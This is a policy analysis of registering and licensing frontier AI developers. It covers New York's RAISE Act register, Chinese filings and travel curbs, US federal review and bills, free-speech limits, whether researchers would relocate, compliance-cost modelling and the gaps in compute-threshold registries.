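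### New York's register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes duties much like California's and adds a register. Section 1428 of the New York General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company that trains its models in Texas but runs them for customers in Manhattan would probably have to file.

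The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each New York office
- its significant owners
- three contacts, the first of whom answers government inquiries

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A private company that raises money frequently may therefore have to update its statement much more often.

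Registered developers share the full cost of running the office. The office publishes a list of those that have filed but keeps their contacts private. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or to correct false information, and can add any unpaid share of the office's costs.

A year of daily fines would total $365,000, or 0.07% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies to a company. The cost-sharing may matter more. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, but a company that hid would still owe its share if caught. The state attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators first passed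 in June 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

This is registration in the strict sense, because section 1428 does not let the office refuse a complete filing. Unlike a laboratory applying to hold anthrax, a company does not have to describe its experiments, submit its staff to background checks or open its premises to inspectors. The section does not exempt research, although the bill that legislators passed in 2025 excluded accredited universities doing academic research from its definition of a large developer.

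The Act's other duties will take more work. Wiley notes that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send the office a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

### China's filings

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules set no compute threshold, and they exempt research laboratories and companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

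The rules call this a filing, but it works like a licence because regulators can delay the launch until they accept it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the answers were acceptable. Prohibited content includes political material as well as ordinary safety hazards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had listed 346 approved services by March 2025. Many companies were willing to apply, but the count doesn't show how many gave up or changed their models first.

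In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of them in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It also doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, so a company can still serve them from computers in China without a licence.

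### Voluntary review in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans and safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review instead. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The public may wait longer, because trusted partners receive the model first, although some news reports described the period as 30 days before public release.

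The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that had been testing models for safety, has no role in the order. A source told Axios that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was preparing the order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

The order bars officials from using the review to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section on reviewing models, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws. According to the Office of Representative Lieu, which was promoting a bill to require shutdown switches, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. If so, a company that declines a voluntary review could still lose the right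 to offer its product.

Outsiders can't easily judge how voluntary the review is. Officials completed the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not released it the following month, according to its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In September Trump also signed an accord with the industry on safety controls (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed that by 31 December each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors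 have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace voluntary review with federal law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A day earlier, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Targeted News Service). The FRONTIER Act is older, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised it since its introduction in July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three:

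| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers |
| Permission before release | Always required | Not routine, but Commerce could block a release | Not routine, but government could block a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes, through licensing | Yes | No |

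All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let states adopt stronger laws. Only MONITOR would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues argue that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests they already see federal review as not entirely optional.

The SAFE AI Act is less clearly a licence but could restrict research more. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A researcher could then need approval for an experiment the company never meant to publish or sell. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce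 Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER set duties that rose with a company's size. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier, about five companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a licensed verifier.

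Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive registrations and license the verifiers who check AI companies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that verifiers can use the industry's expertise and update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But the verifiers, like independent ethics boards, would compete for the business of the companies they check, which could make them lenient.

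### Should advanced AI need a licence?

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly once someone copies or steals them. Penalties imposed after the harm may therefore come too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested licences to deploy, or even to develop, the most advanced models as one way to enforce the standards. They cited the Select Agent Program as a precedent for requiring permission before dangerous work begins.

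AI models most resemble dangerous pathogens in that their developers can lose control of them. A company can't recall stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), just as a laboratory can't recall an escaped virus. The comparison is weaker before training starts. An official considering an application to handle anthrax knows roughly what anthrax does, but nobody can know exactly what a new model will be able to do until someone has trained it. Regulators must therefore rely on forecasts when they license training, but they can test a model before licensing its release.

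Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training costs would keep falling until too many people could build a powerful model for the government to stop them all. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect a huge number of products. The rising cost of computation has so far limited how many developers can compete at the frontier, which supports Anderljung and colleagues' position. But building a model with a given ability becomes cheaper every year, so a licence could at best delay that ability's spread.

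McKernon and colleagues propose a registry without licensing, which avoids much of this dispute. The government would know who was building large models without having to predict which were dangerous. But it would have no power to stop a model, so the choice between registration alone and licensing depends mainly on whether officials would have enough warning to act under some other law.

### Free speech and prior restraint

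American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, which lawyers call prior restraints. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that this licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but by then the government was loosening its rules. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

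AI developers could argue that model weights deserve the same protection, especially when a researcher publishes them. Defenders of licensing could answer that people run weights rather than read them, and cite a 2001 appeals court decision against a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban because it targeted what the program did. Courts are therefore probably more likely to uphold a licensing requirement for operating a model as a commercial service than one for publishing its weights, and least likely to uphold one for publishing a paper.

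Mandatory disclosure can also be challenged in court, because the Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report their policies on hate speech and misinformation. Late in 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, but a judge declined to suspend it. A list of names, addresses and owners, like New York's, is much harder to challenge, because businesses already file similar details for tax and company law and the filings express no opinion.

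In 2004 the legal scholar Philip Hamburger made the same argument about ethics review of research, which he called a form of speech licensing because scientists need a board's approval before they can ask people questions. Review boards have nonetheless survived for half a century.

### The exam for software engineers

A government could also license individual engineers, as states license doctors. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and in 2013 NCEES, the national body that writes engineering exams, introduced a software engineering exam. It held the exam five times, and only 81 people took it. In 2018, NCEES announced that it would discontinue the exam after one last session in 2019.

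Few programmers had any reason to sit the licensing exam. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a licence gave them no new right. The exam's failure therefore shows that programmers won't seek a licence they don't need, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a compulsory one. It also suggests that a voluntary certificate for AI developers would attract few people unless employers or the law demanded it.

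The profession was divided over licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. It doubted that an exam could test the right knowledge in a field that changed so quickly. That objection is stronger for AI, where methods can go out of date within a year or two.

Individual licences also fit poorly with how companies build advanced models. Hundreds of people may work on a model, but executives decide when to release it, so licensing engineers would do little to prevent a reckless release. A licensing exam would also exclude talented newcomers without formal training. The case for background checks is stronger, because a single employee could steal a model. The check for access to select agents screens for security threats, not competence. Regulators could require the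 same check only for people with access to a model's weights, which would exempt most researchers.

### What developers have filed

The leading developers had little to change when SB 53 took effect, so the extra burden of compliance (C in the earlier inequality) was small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published voluntary safety frameworks before California required them. In December 2025 Anthropic added a separate document on how it would comply with the new law. Companies were also already publishing "system cards", long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Under New York's law, a developer can use a system card in place of a separate transparency report, as long as it includes the required information, according to Wiley.

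The public can read the companies' frameworks but not their filings on internal risks, and nobody has published a count of those filings. This makes it easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has told the state everything it should have. California is due to begin publishing anonymous summaries of incident reports in 2027.

Outsiders may dispute whether a company follows the framework it has published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because its framework required those protections only for models that could also act independently for long periods.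 It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a weakness in punishing companies for breaking promises they write themselves. A company with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one that commits to a specific test, so the threat of a fine could make frameworks less informative. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying how detailed a framework must be, which Ziosi and colleagues say California has yet to decide.

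### Signing and refusing the European code

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show that they met the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. More than two dozen companies signed within weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

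Despite its refusal, Meta still had to meet the same legal duties and could expect more questions from regulators about how it was doing so. The refusal is weak evidence that Meta would resist registration, because the company objected to other parts of the code and gave up only a convenient way to prove compliance.

Several companies have also withheld or delayed AI products in Europe:

- Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
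- Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, blaming EU competition law.
- Meta's licence for its 2024 models that could interpret images barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute at the time concerned the use of Europeans' data for training.

None of these decisions was a response to a duty to register or notify. But they show that a company will hold back a product when it is unsure what the law allows or when complying would mean redesigning it. Most of the delays were temporary, and they affected customers more than researchers, who could continue the same work.

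### Lobbying over the rules

Some companies have changed their views on licensing as it has become more likely. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework*. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would spare developers from state AI laws. Its early support for licensing may have been sincere, but a licence that only large companies could afford would also have protected it from smaller rivals.

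Industry pressure seems to have weakened the federal review before it began. Trump postponed the signing of a broader order, planned for 21 May 2026, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). The signed order gives it 30 days, which is much closer to what industry wanted.

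Anthropic has supported some rules and tried to shape others. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safeguards. But in October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

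The evidence from biology is of little use for predicting lobbying by AI developers. A microbiologist who disliked the select agent rules had little hope of changing them alone, but the few companies that would bear most of the cost of AI licensing can afford to lobby for changes to the law before they have to comply with it.

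## Would AI researchers and labs quit or relocate?

Few AI researchers or large labs would quit or move just because they had to register. Filing would cost them little, and a company that wants customers in a country has to follow its rules wherever the company's head office is. If compliance were expensive, small academic groups would probably be the first to give up regulated work. Background checks on staff and licences for training could drive away more people and projects, but there is little direct evidence on the effects of either. The best-known relocation by an AI company had more to do with investors than with safety rules.

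### What holds AI research in place

American stem-cell research shrank after 2001 because laboratories lost federal money. A government can't do the same to the leading AI companies, which don't depend on research grants. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese total, according to Stanford figures in Fortune (2026). A company that moved far from those investors might struggle to replace them. University groups are more like the stem-cell laboratories, because many depend on public grants and would have to accept the conditions attached.

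AI researchers can move more easily than microbiologists. A plague specialist needs a secure laboratory and permission to hold the bacteria, but an AI researcher can use the same data centre from another country. The chips are harder to move. A training run at California's threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100 chips running for three months. A lab could rent that capacity abroad, but it would compete with other customers, and American export controls limit where companies can sell the best chips. Still, a lab can send a training run abroad without moving any staff, while a microbiologist would have to find a foreign partner to run the experiment.

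A researcher at a leading company would take a large pay cut in almost any job outside the field, so the alternative to staying (A in the earlier inequality) is worth little. But a foreign rival can afford to pay for the move abroad. For a university researcher tired of paperwork, joining a company that employs people to do it is easier than quitting or relocating.

### Why moving the office rarely helps

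A rule on deployment applies where people use the model. If OpenAI moved its head office from San Francisco to Singapore, it would still have to file in New York before serving customers there. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that put models on the European market, which is presumably why many American developers signed its code of practice.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in annual sales in a country that introduces a rule costing $500,000 a year. Moving the head office saves nothing, because the rule still applies to those sales. Withdrawing from the country saves the $500,000, but even if only a tenth of the revenue is profit, the company loses $100 million a year, or 200 times what it saves.

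If a rule on training applies only to chips inside the country, a developer can avoid the rule by training a model abroad and still sell it at home, unless the law also bars unlicensed models from the home market. A rule on deployment may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Governments can also disregard where a company is based. Gordon (2026) notes in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore while fighting a threatened American ban, and that the fashion company Shein became Singaporean before trying to list its shares in New York. Shein had not listed anywhere by April 2026. TikTok still had to deal with the ban, because American officials objected to who controlled it, and opening an office in Singapore did not change that. A deal in late 2025 cut its Chinese parent's stake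 to 19.9% (Internet Governance Project, 2026).

### Where AI researchers say they would go

In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 completed the survey. Among those living outside the United States, 58% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. The figures were 35% for Britain and 28% for Canada. Respondents also chose which of six factors would matter in a move:

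| Factor | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in their current country | 24% |

Research regulation was not on the list, so the survey can't show how much it matters. Some respondents may have counted it as part of the professional environment or the political climate. The answers also predate ChatGPT and nearly every AI law.

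People seem to overestimate how likely they are to leave. Among respondents living in the United States, 63% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving to at least one other country, while 37% named no country they were likely to move to. If those estimates were accurate, at least 16% of the whole group (0.63 × 0.25) should have left within three years.

Records of actual careers show fewer departures. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2% a year, during a period that included visa delays, a pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. The two groups are not the same. Sheehan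 and Zhuang also classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone who moved to an American company's London office would probably count as having stayed, but this is unlikely to hide a large exodus.

A Hoover Institution study found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's main papers had ended up in China. This figure doesn't show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States, because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for measuring that share because it starts with people who were already in the United States.

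The larger change has been in arrivals. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave, according to Fortune. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China were still working there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. AI regulation can hardly explain this, because the United States had almost none for most of that time. Visa problems and better jobs in China are more likely causes.

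### Threats to leave

Companies have an extra reason to exaggerate how likely they are to leave, because the threat may weaken the law. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and two years later it signed the EU's AI code of practice. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter California bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that warning was never tested.

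Researchers can make threats too. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, barred papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions. Gordon reports that Chinese organisations called for a boycott and that the conference soon reversed its decision, so again the threat never had to be carried out.

In a survey that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite, AI researchers with American doctorates who had chosen to leave the country most often gave jobs (58%) and family and friends (57%) abroad as their reasons. A third called the American immigration system highly relevant to their decision.

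### Manus leaves China

Manus, a Chinese start-up, makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human help. It launched its agent in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million the next month. By mid-2025 Manus had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore under a new holding company in the Cayman Islands. It relocated 40 of its 120 employees and laid off the rest, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). It also blocked users in China from its website.

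Manus and outside observers have given several explanations:

- Manus told a Chinese news site that it had adjusted some teams to improve efficiency, according to TechNode (2025).
- It later said that it had always meant to be an international company, and that leaving would let it use American AI models such as Claude.
- KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cited reports that it mainly wanted to escape tightening Chinese regulation.
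- The Internet Governance Project blamed American rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI companies.
- Gordon suggested that a Singaporean company might also find it easier to buy advanced chips.

The American investment rules fit the timing best. Manus began cutting its Chinese ties soon after Benchmark invested, and the US Treasury was reportedly examining that investment. Efficiency might explain the layoffs, but not why Manus would turn away every customer in China. Chinese regulation could explain that, since a chatbot doesn't need approval there if it isn't available to the Chinese public. Manus may have had several of these motives, but none of the accounts mentions a specific safety rule that it was trying to avoid.

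The move worked for only a few months. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, for a reported $2 billion. Chinese officials said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They reportedly barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By October Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million from investors including China's Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). It was also reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing.

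Manus is a poor guide to what a large American lab would do about registration. It had few people to move, owned no reported large data centres, and stood to gain a $2 billion sale, but two-thirds of its staff still did not relocate.

### China's travel approvals

China has since made it harder for AI staff to leave. Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips (Bloomberg, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, May 2026). Now leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they travel (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). For them, a duty much like registration has become a licensing requirement. Officials choose them for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer, and it is unclear how many people are covered.

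The controls have spread since then. New investment rules that took effect in July restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with banned exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. From 15 September, officials could stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology-export rules in a way that endangered industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that China's internet regulator said people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to fear. Later that month, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

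A fall in departures from China would therefore not show that its researchers were happier to stay. The approvals could also cause some departures. Bloomberg noted that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers, before they were important enough to restrict. Gordon expects founders may start companies abroad for similar reasons. Nobody has published data on either response. One test would be whether new Chinese AI graduates became more likely to take their first job abroad after May 2026, compared with graduates in fields the approvals don't cover.

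### Who gives up first

Suppose an AI rule costs every organisation it covers $500,000 a year for a compliance officer, extra security and an audit. New York's form should cost far less, but the CDC estimated that the 2002 pathogen rule would cost up to $730,400 per institution.

| Organisation | Yearly budget | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Academic group | $1 million | 50% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 2.5% |
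| Large developer | $5 billion | 0.01% |

Each organisation could instead study smaller models that the rule doesn't cover. If a dollar spent on those models produces 70% as much value, the academic group can choose between $500,000 of research under the rule and the equivalent of $700,000 outside it. It will switch. The start-up would have $19.5 million left after complying, against the equivalent of $14 million if it switched, so it will comply. In general, an organisation complies when

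B ≥ F ÷ (1 − s)

B is a lab's budget, F is the fixed cost of compliance, and s is the value of a dollar spent on the unregulated alternative compared with one spent on the regulated work. The lab does better by switching to the alternative if B is less than F ÷ (1 − s). With F at $500,000 and s at 0.7, that threshold is about $1.7 million. If small models were almost as useful, with s at 0.95, it would rise to $10 million.

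Academic groups are more likely than large developers to give up regulated work, because they have small budgets and can often publish good research on a small model instead. A large developer can't easily sell a small model to customers who want the best available. Most academic groups that gave up regulated work would therefore stay in AI, but those whose research requires a large model would lose more.

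This result depends on who pays for compliance. If ten groups at a university shared one compliance office, each would pay $50,000 and keep $950,000 for research, so all ten would comply.

### Predictions for company registration

The predictions below assume a national law in the United States and cover the first two years after it takes effect. High confidence means roughly a 90% chance of being right, moderate about 75% and low about 60%. The predictions for academics and start-ups assume a lower threshold than California's, because California's would exempt most of them.

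Registration here means a filing like New York's, which would add little to what large labs already disclose. Developers who publish their models' weights are a little harder to predict, because some are volunteers without a legal department.

| Group | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs | All of them file and stay | High | One moves its headquarters or withdraws its models, and its own documents blame the rule |
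| Start-ups | Fewer than one in 50 moves abroad because of the rule | High | Departures exceed those of similar start-ups just below the threshold by more than two percentage points |
| Academics | They keep using covered models | Moderate | Their papers on covered models fall by more than 10% relative to papers on other models |
| Open-weight developers | Companies keep releasing weights from the United States | Moderate | Their American releases fall by more than 10% relative to those of closed models |

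### Predictions for vetting individuals

Background checks would probably affect AI more than they affected biology. The Select Agent Program refuses very few people, and it bans nationals of countries that few scientists in America come from. AI depends much more on foreigners. Among the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019, 31% had first degrees from the United States and 27% from China, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. A check of criminal records alone might exclude almost nobody, but some labs could lose a large part of their staff under a check that excluded Chinese nationals.

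The checks could also drive away people who would have passed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The predictions depend on two assumptions, that everyone with access to an advanced model's unreleased weights needs a check and that nationality can count against them.

| Group | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
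|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs | The labs stay, but Chinese-born researchers leave faster | Moderate | These researchers' departures from the country stay at about 2% a year |
| Start-ups | More of them rent access to other companies' models, so that fewer staff need checks | Moderate | Start-ups train as many covered models as before |
| Academics | Groups with many foreign students switch to uncovered models more often than other groups do | Moderate | The two kinds of group switch at the same rate |
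| Open-weight developers | Few of them move, since the checks no longer matter once the weights are public | Low | They move staff abroad more often than closed developers do |

### Predictions for training licences

Licences would be the first of these rules to cost large labs much, because labs would have to wait for approval. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 32,000 chips idle during a 90-day review would cost about $140 million, as much as the training run itself. A lab would probably give the chips other work in the meantime, but it could still fall behind a rival in a country without licences. It might then want to rent chips abroad, which it could do without moving its staff or head office.

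Start-ups and academics have less reason to apply for a licence, because most can build on a model that someone else has trained. The table is for a hypothetical rule that requires a licence for each large training run in the United States but lets companies sell models they train abroad.

| Group | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs | They keep their headquarters, but at least one moves a large training run abroad | Low | No lab trains a covered model abroad, or one moves its headquarters because of the rule |
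| Start-ups | Most use existing models instead of applying | High | More than half of the start-ups that had trained covered models apply for a licence |
| Academics | Very few apply | High | Universities receive more than one in ten licences |
| Open-weight developers | They move training abroad more often than closed developers do | Moderate | Closed developers move it at least as often |

Open-weight developers have more freedom to move because users can download their models from another country. A small group that earns nothing from American customers would lose little by training and publishing elsewhere, while a large company that also sells cloud services in the United States has much more to lose by annoying the government. American users might hardly notice the change. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many American start-ups already build on Chinese open models such as Moonshot's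 Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was one of the ten researchers in their sample who went to China.

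## How would registration affect AI incident reports and safety research?

Registration would probably increase the number of incident reports and have little effect on most AI safety research, because much of that research uses models far below any compute threshold now in force. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some leading models, and a registry without inspectors would collect little information about models that companies use only internally. Background checks and licences carry larger risks, because they could make staff less willing to report borderline incidents and make it harder for outsiders to test models before release.

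### What a registry can check

A registry contains what developers choose to report, so an official can verify an entry only by comparing it with evidence from another source.

| Subject | Outside evidence | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use | How the company divided it between models |
| Releases | The model itself, which others can test | Earlier versions and private test results |
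| Internal use | Very little | Which models are running and what they do |
| Incidents | Complaints from victims, accounts from staff | Accidents that affect nobody outside |

A cloud company's records could confirm that a lab used 69 million chip-hours, enough to reach California's threshold. But the records might look much the same whether the lab had trained one model with 10²⁶ operations or ten with 10²⁵ each. To tell the difference, an official would need the lab's training logs or an inspector who could read them.

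### Leading models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have usually been too high.

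This isn't evasion, since a company has good reason to train a good model as cheaply as it can, and Anthropic published the information itself. The threshold misses these models because it is based on the amount of computation used in training, which has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

The method of counting doesn't explain the gap either. California counts both the original training run and later training, such as reinforcement learning. The Anthropic figure also includes both, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN argued that the figure was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

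A company can count as a frontier developer if only one of its models exceeds the threshold. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more computing power. A register of companies could therefore include Anthropic even if the duties attached to each model did not apply to much of what it sells. For example, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

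Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's level, would cover more of these models. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most academic groups could not. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected in November that a federal threshold at this level could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If Kaplan is right, many leading models used less compute than that, and a threshold based on Sacks's figure would miss even more models.

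Regulators could measure something closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Labs would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

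### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies when a model is released does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. China's approvals, the voluntary American review and California's model reports all apply around the time a company offers a model to others. A company could use a model for months to write code or help design its successor before any of them applied.

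California's summaries of internal risks and New York's register both cover information from inside the company, but New York's filing lists addresses and owners rather than models.

Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computation. A registry could collect the same figures from every large developer, but someone would still need to check them, since each lab decides for itself what counts as research that AI performed.

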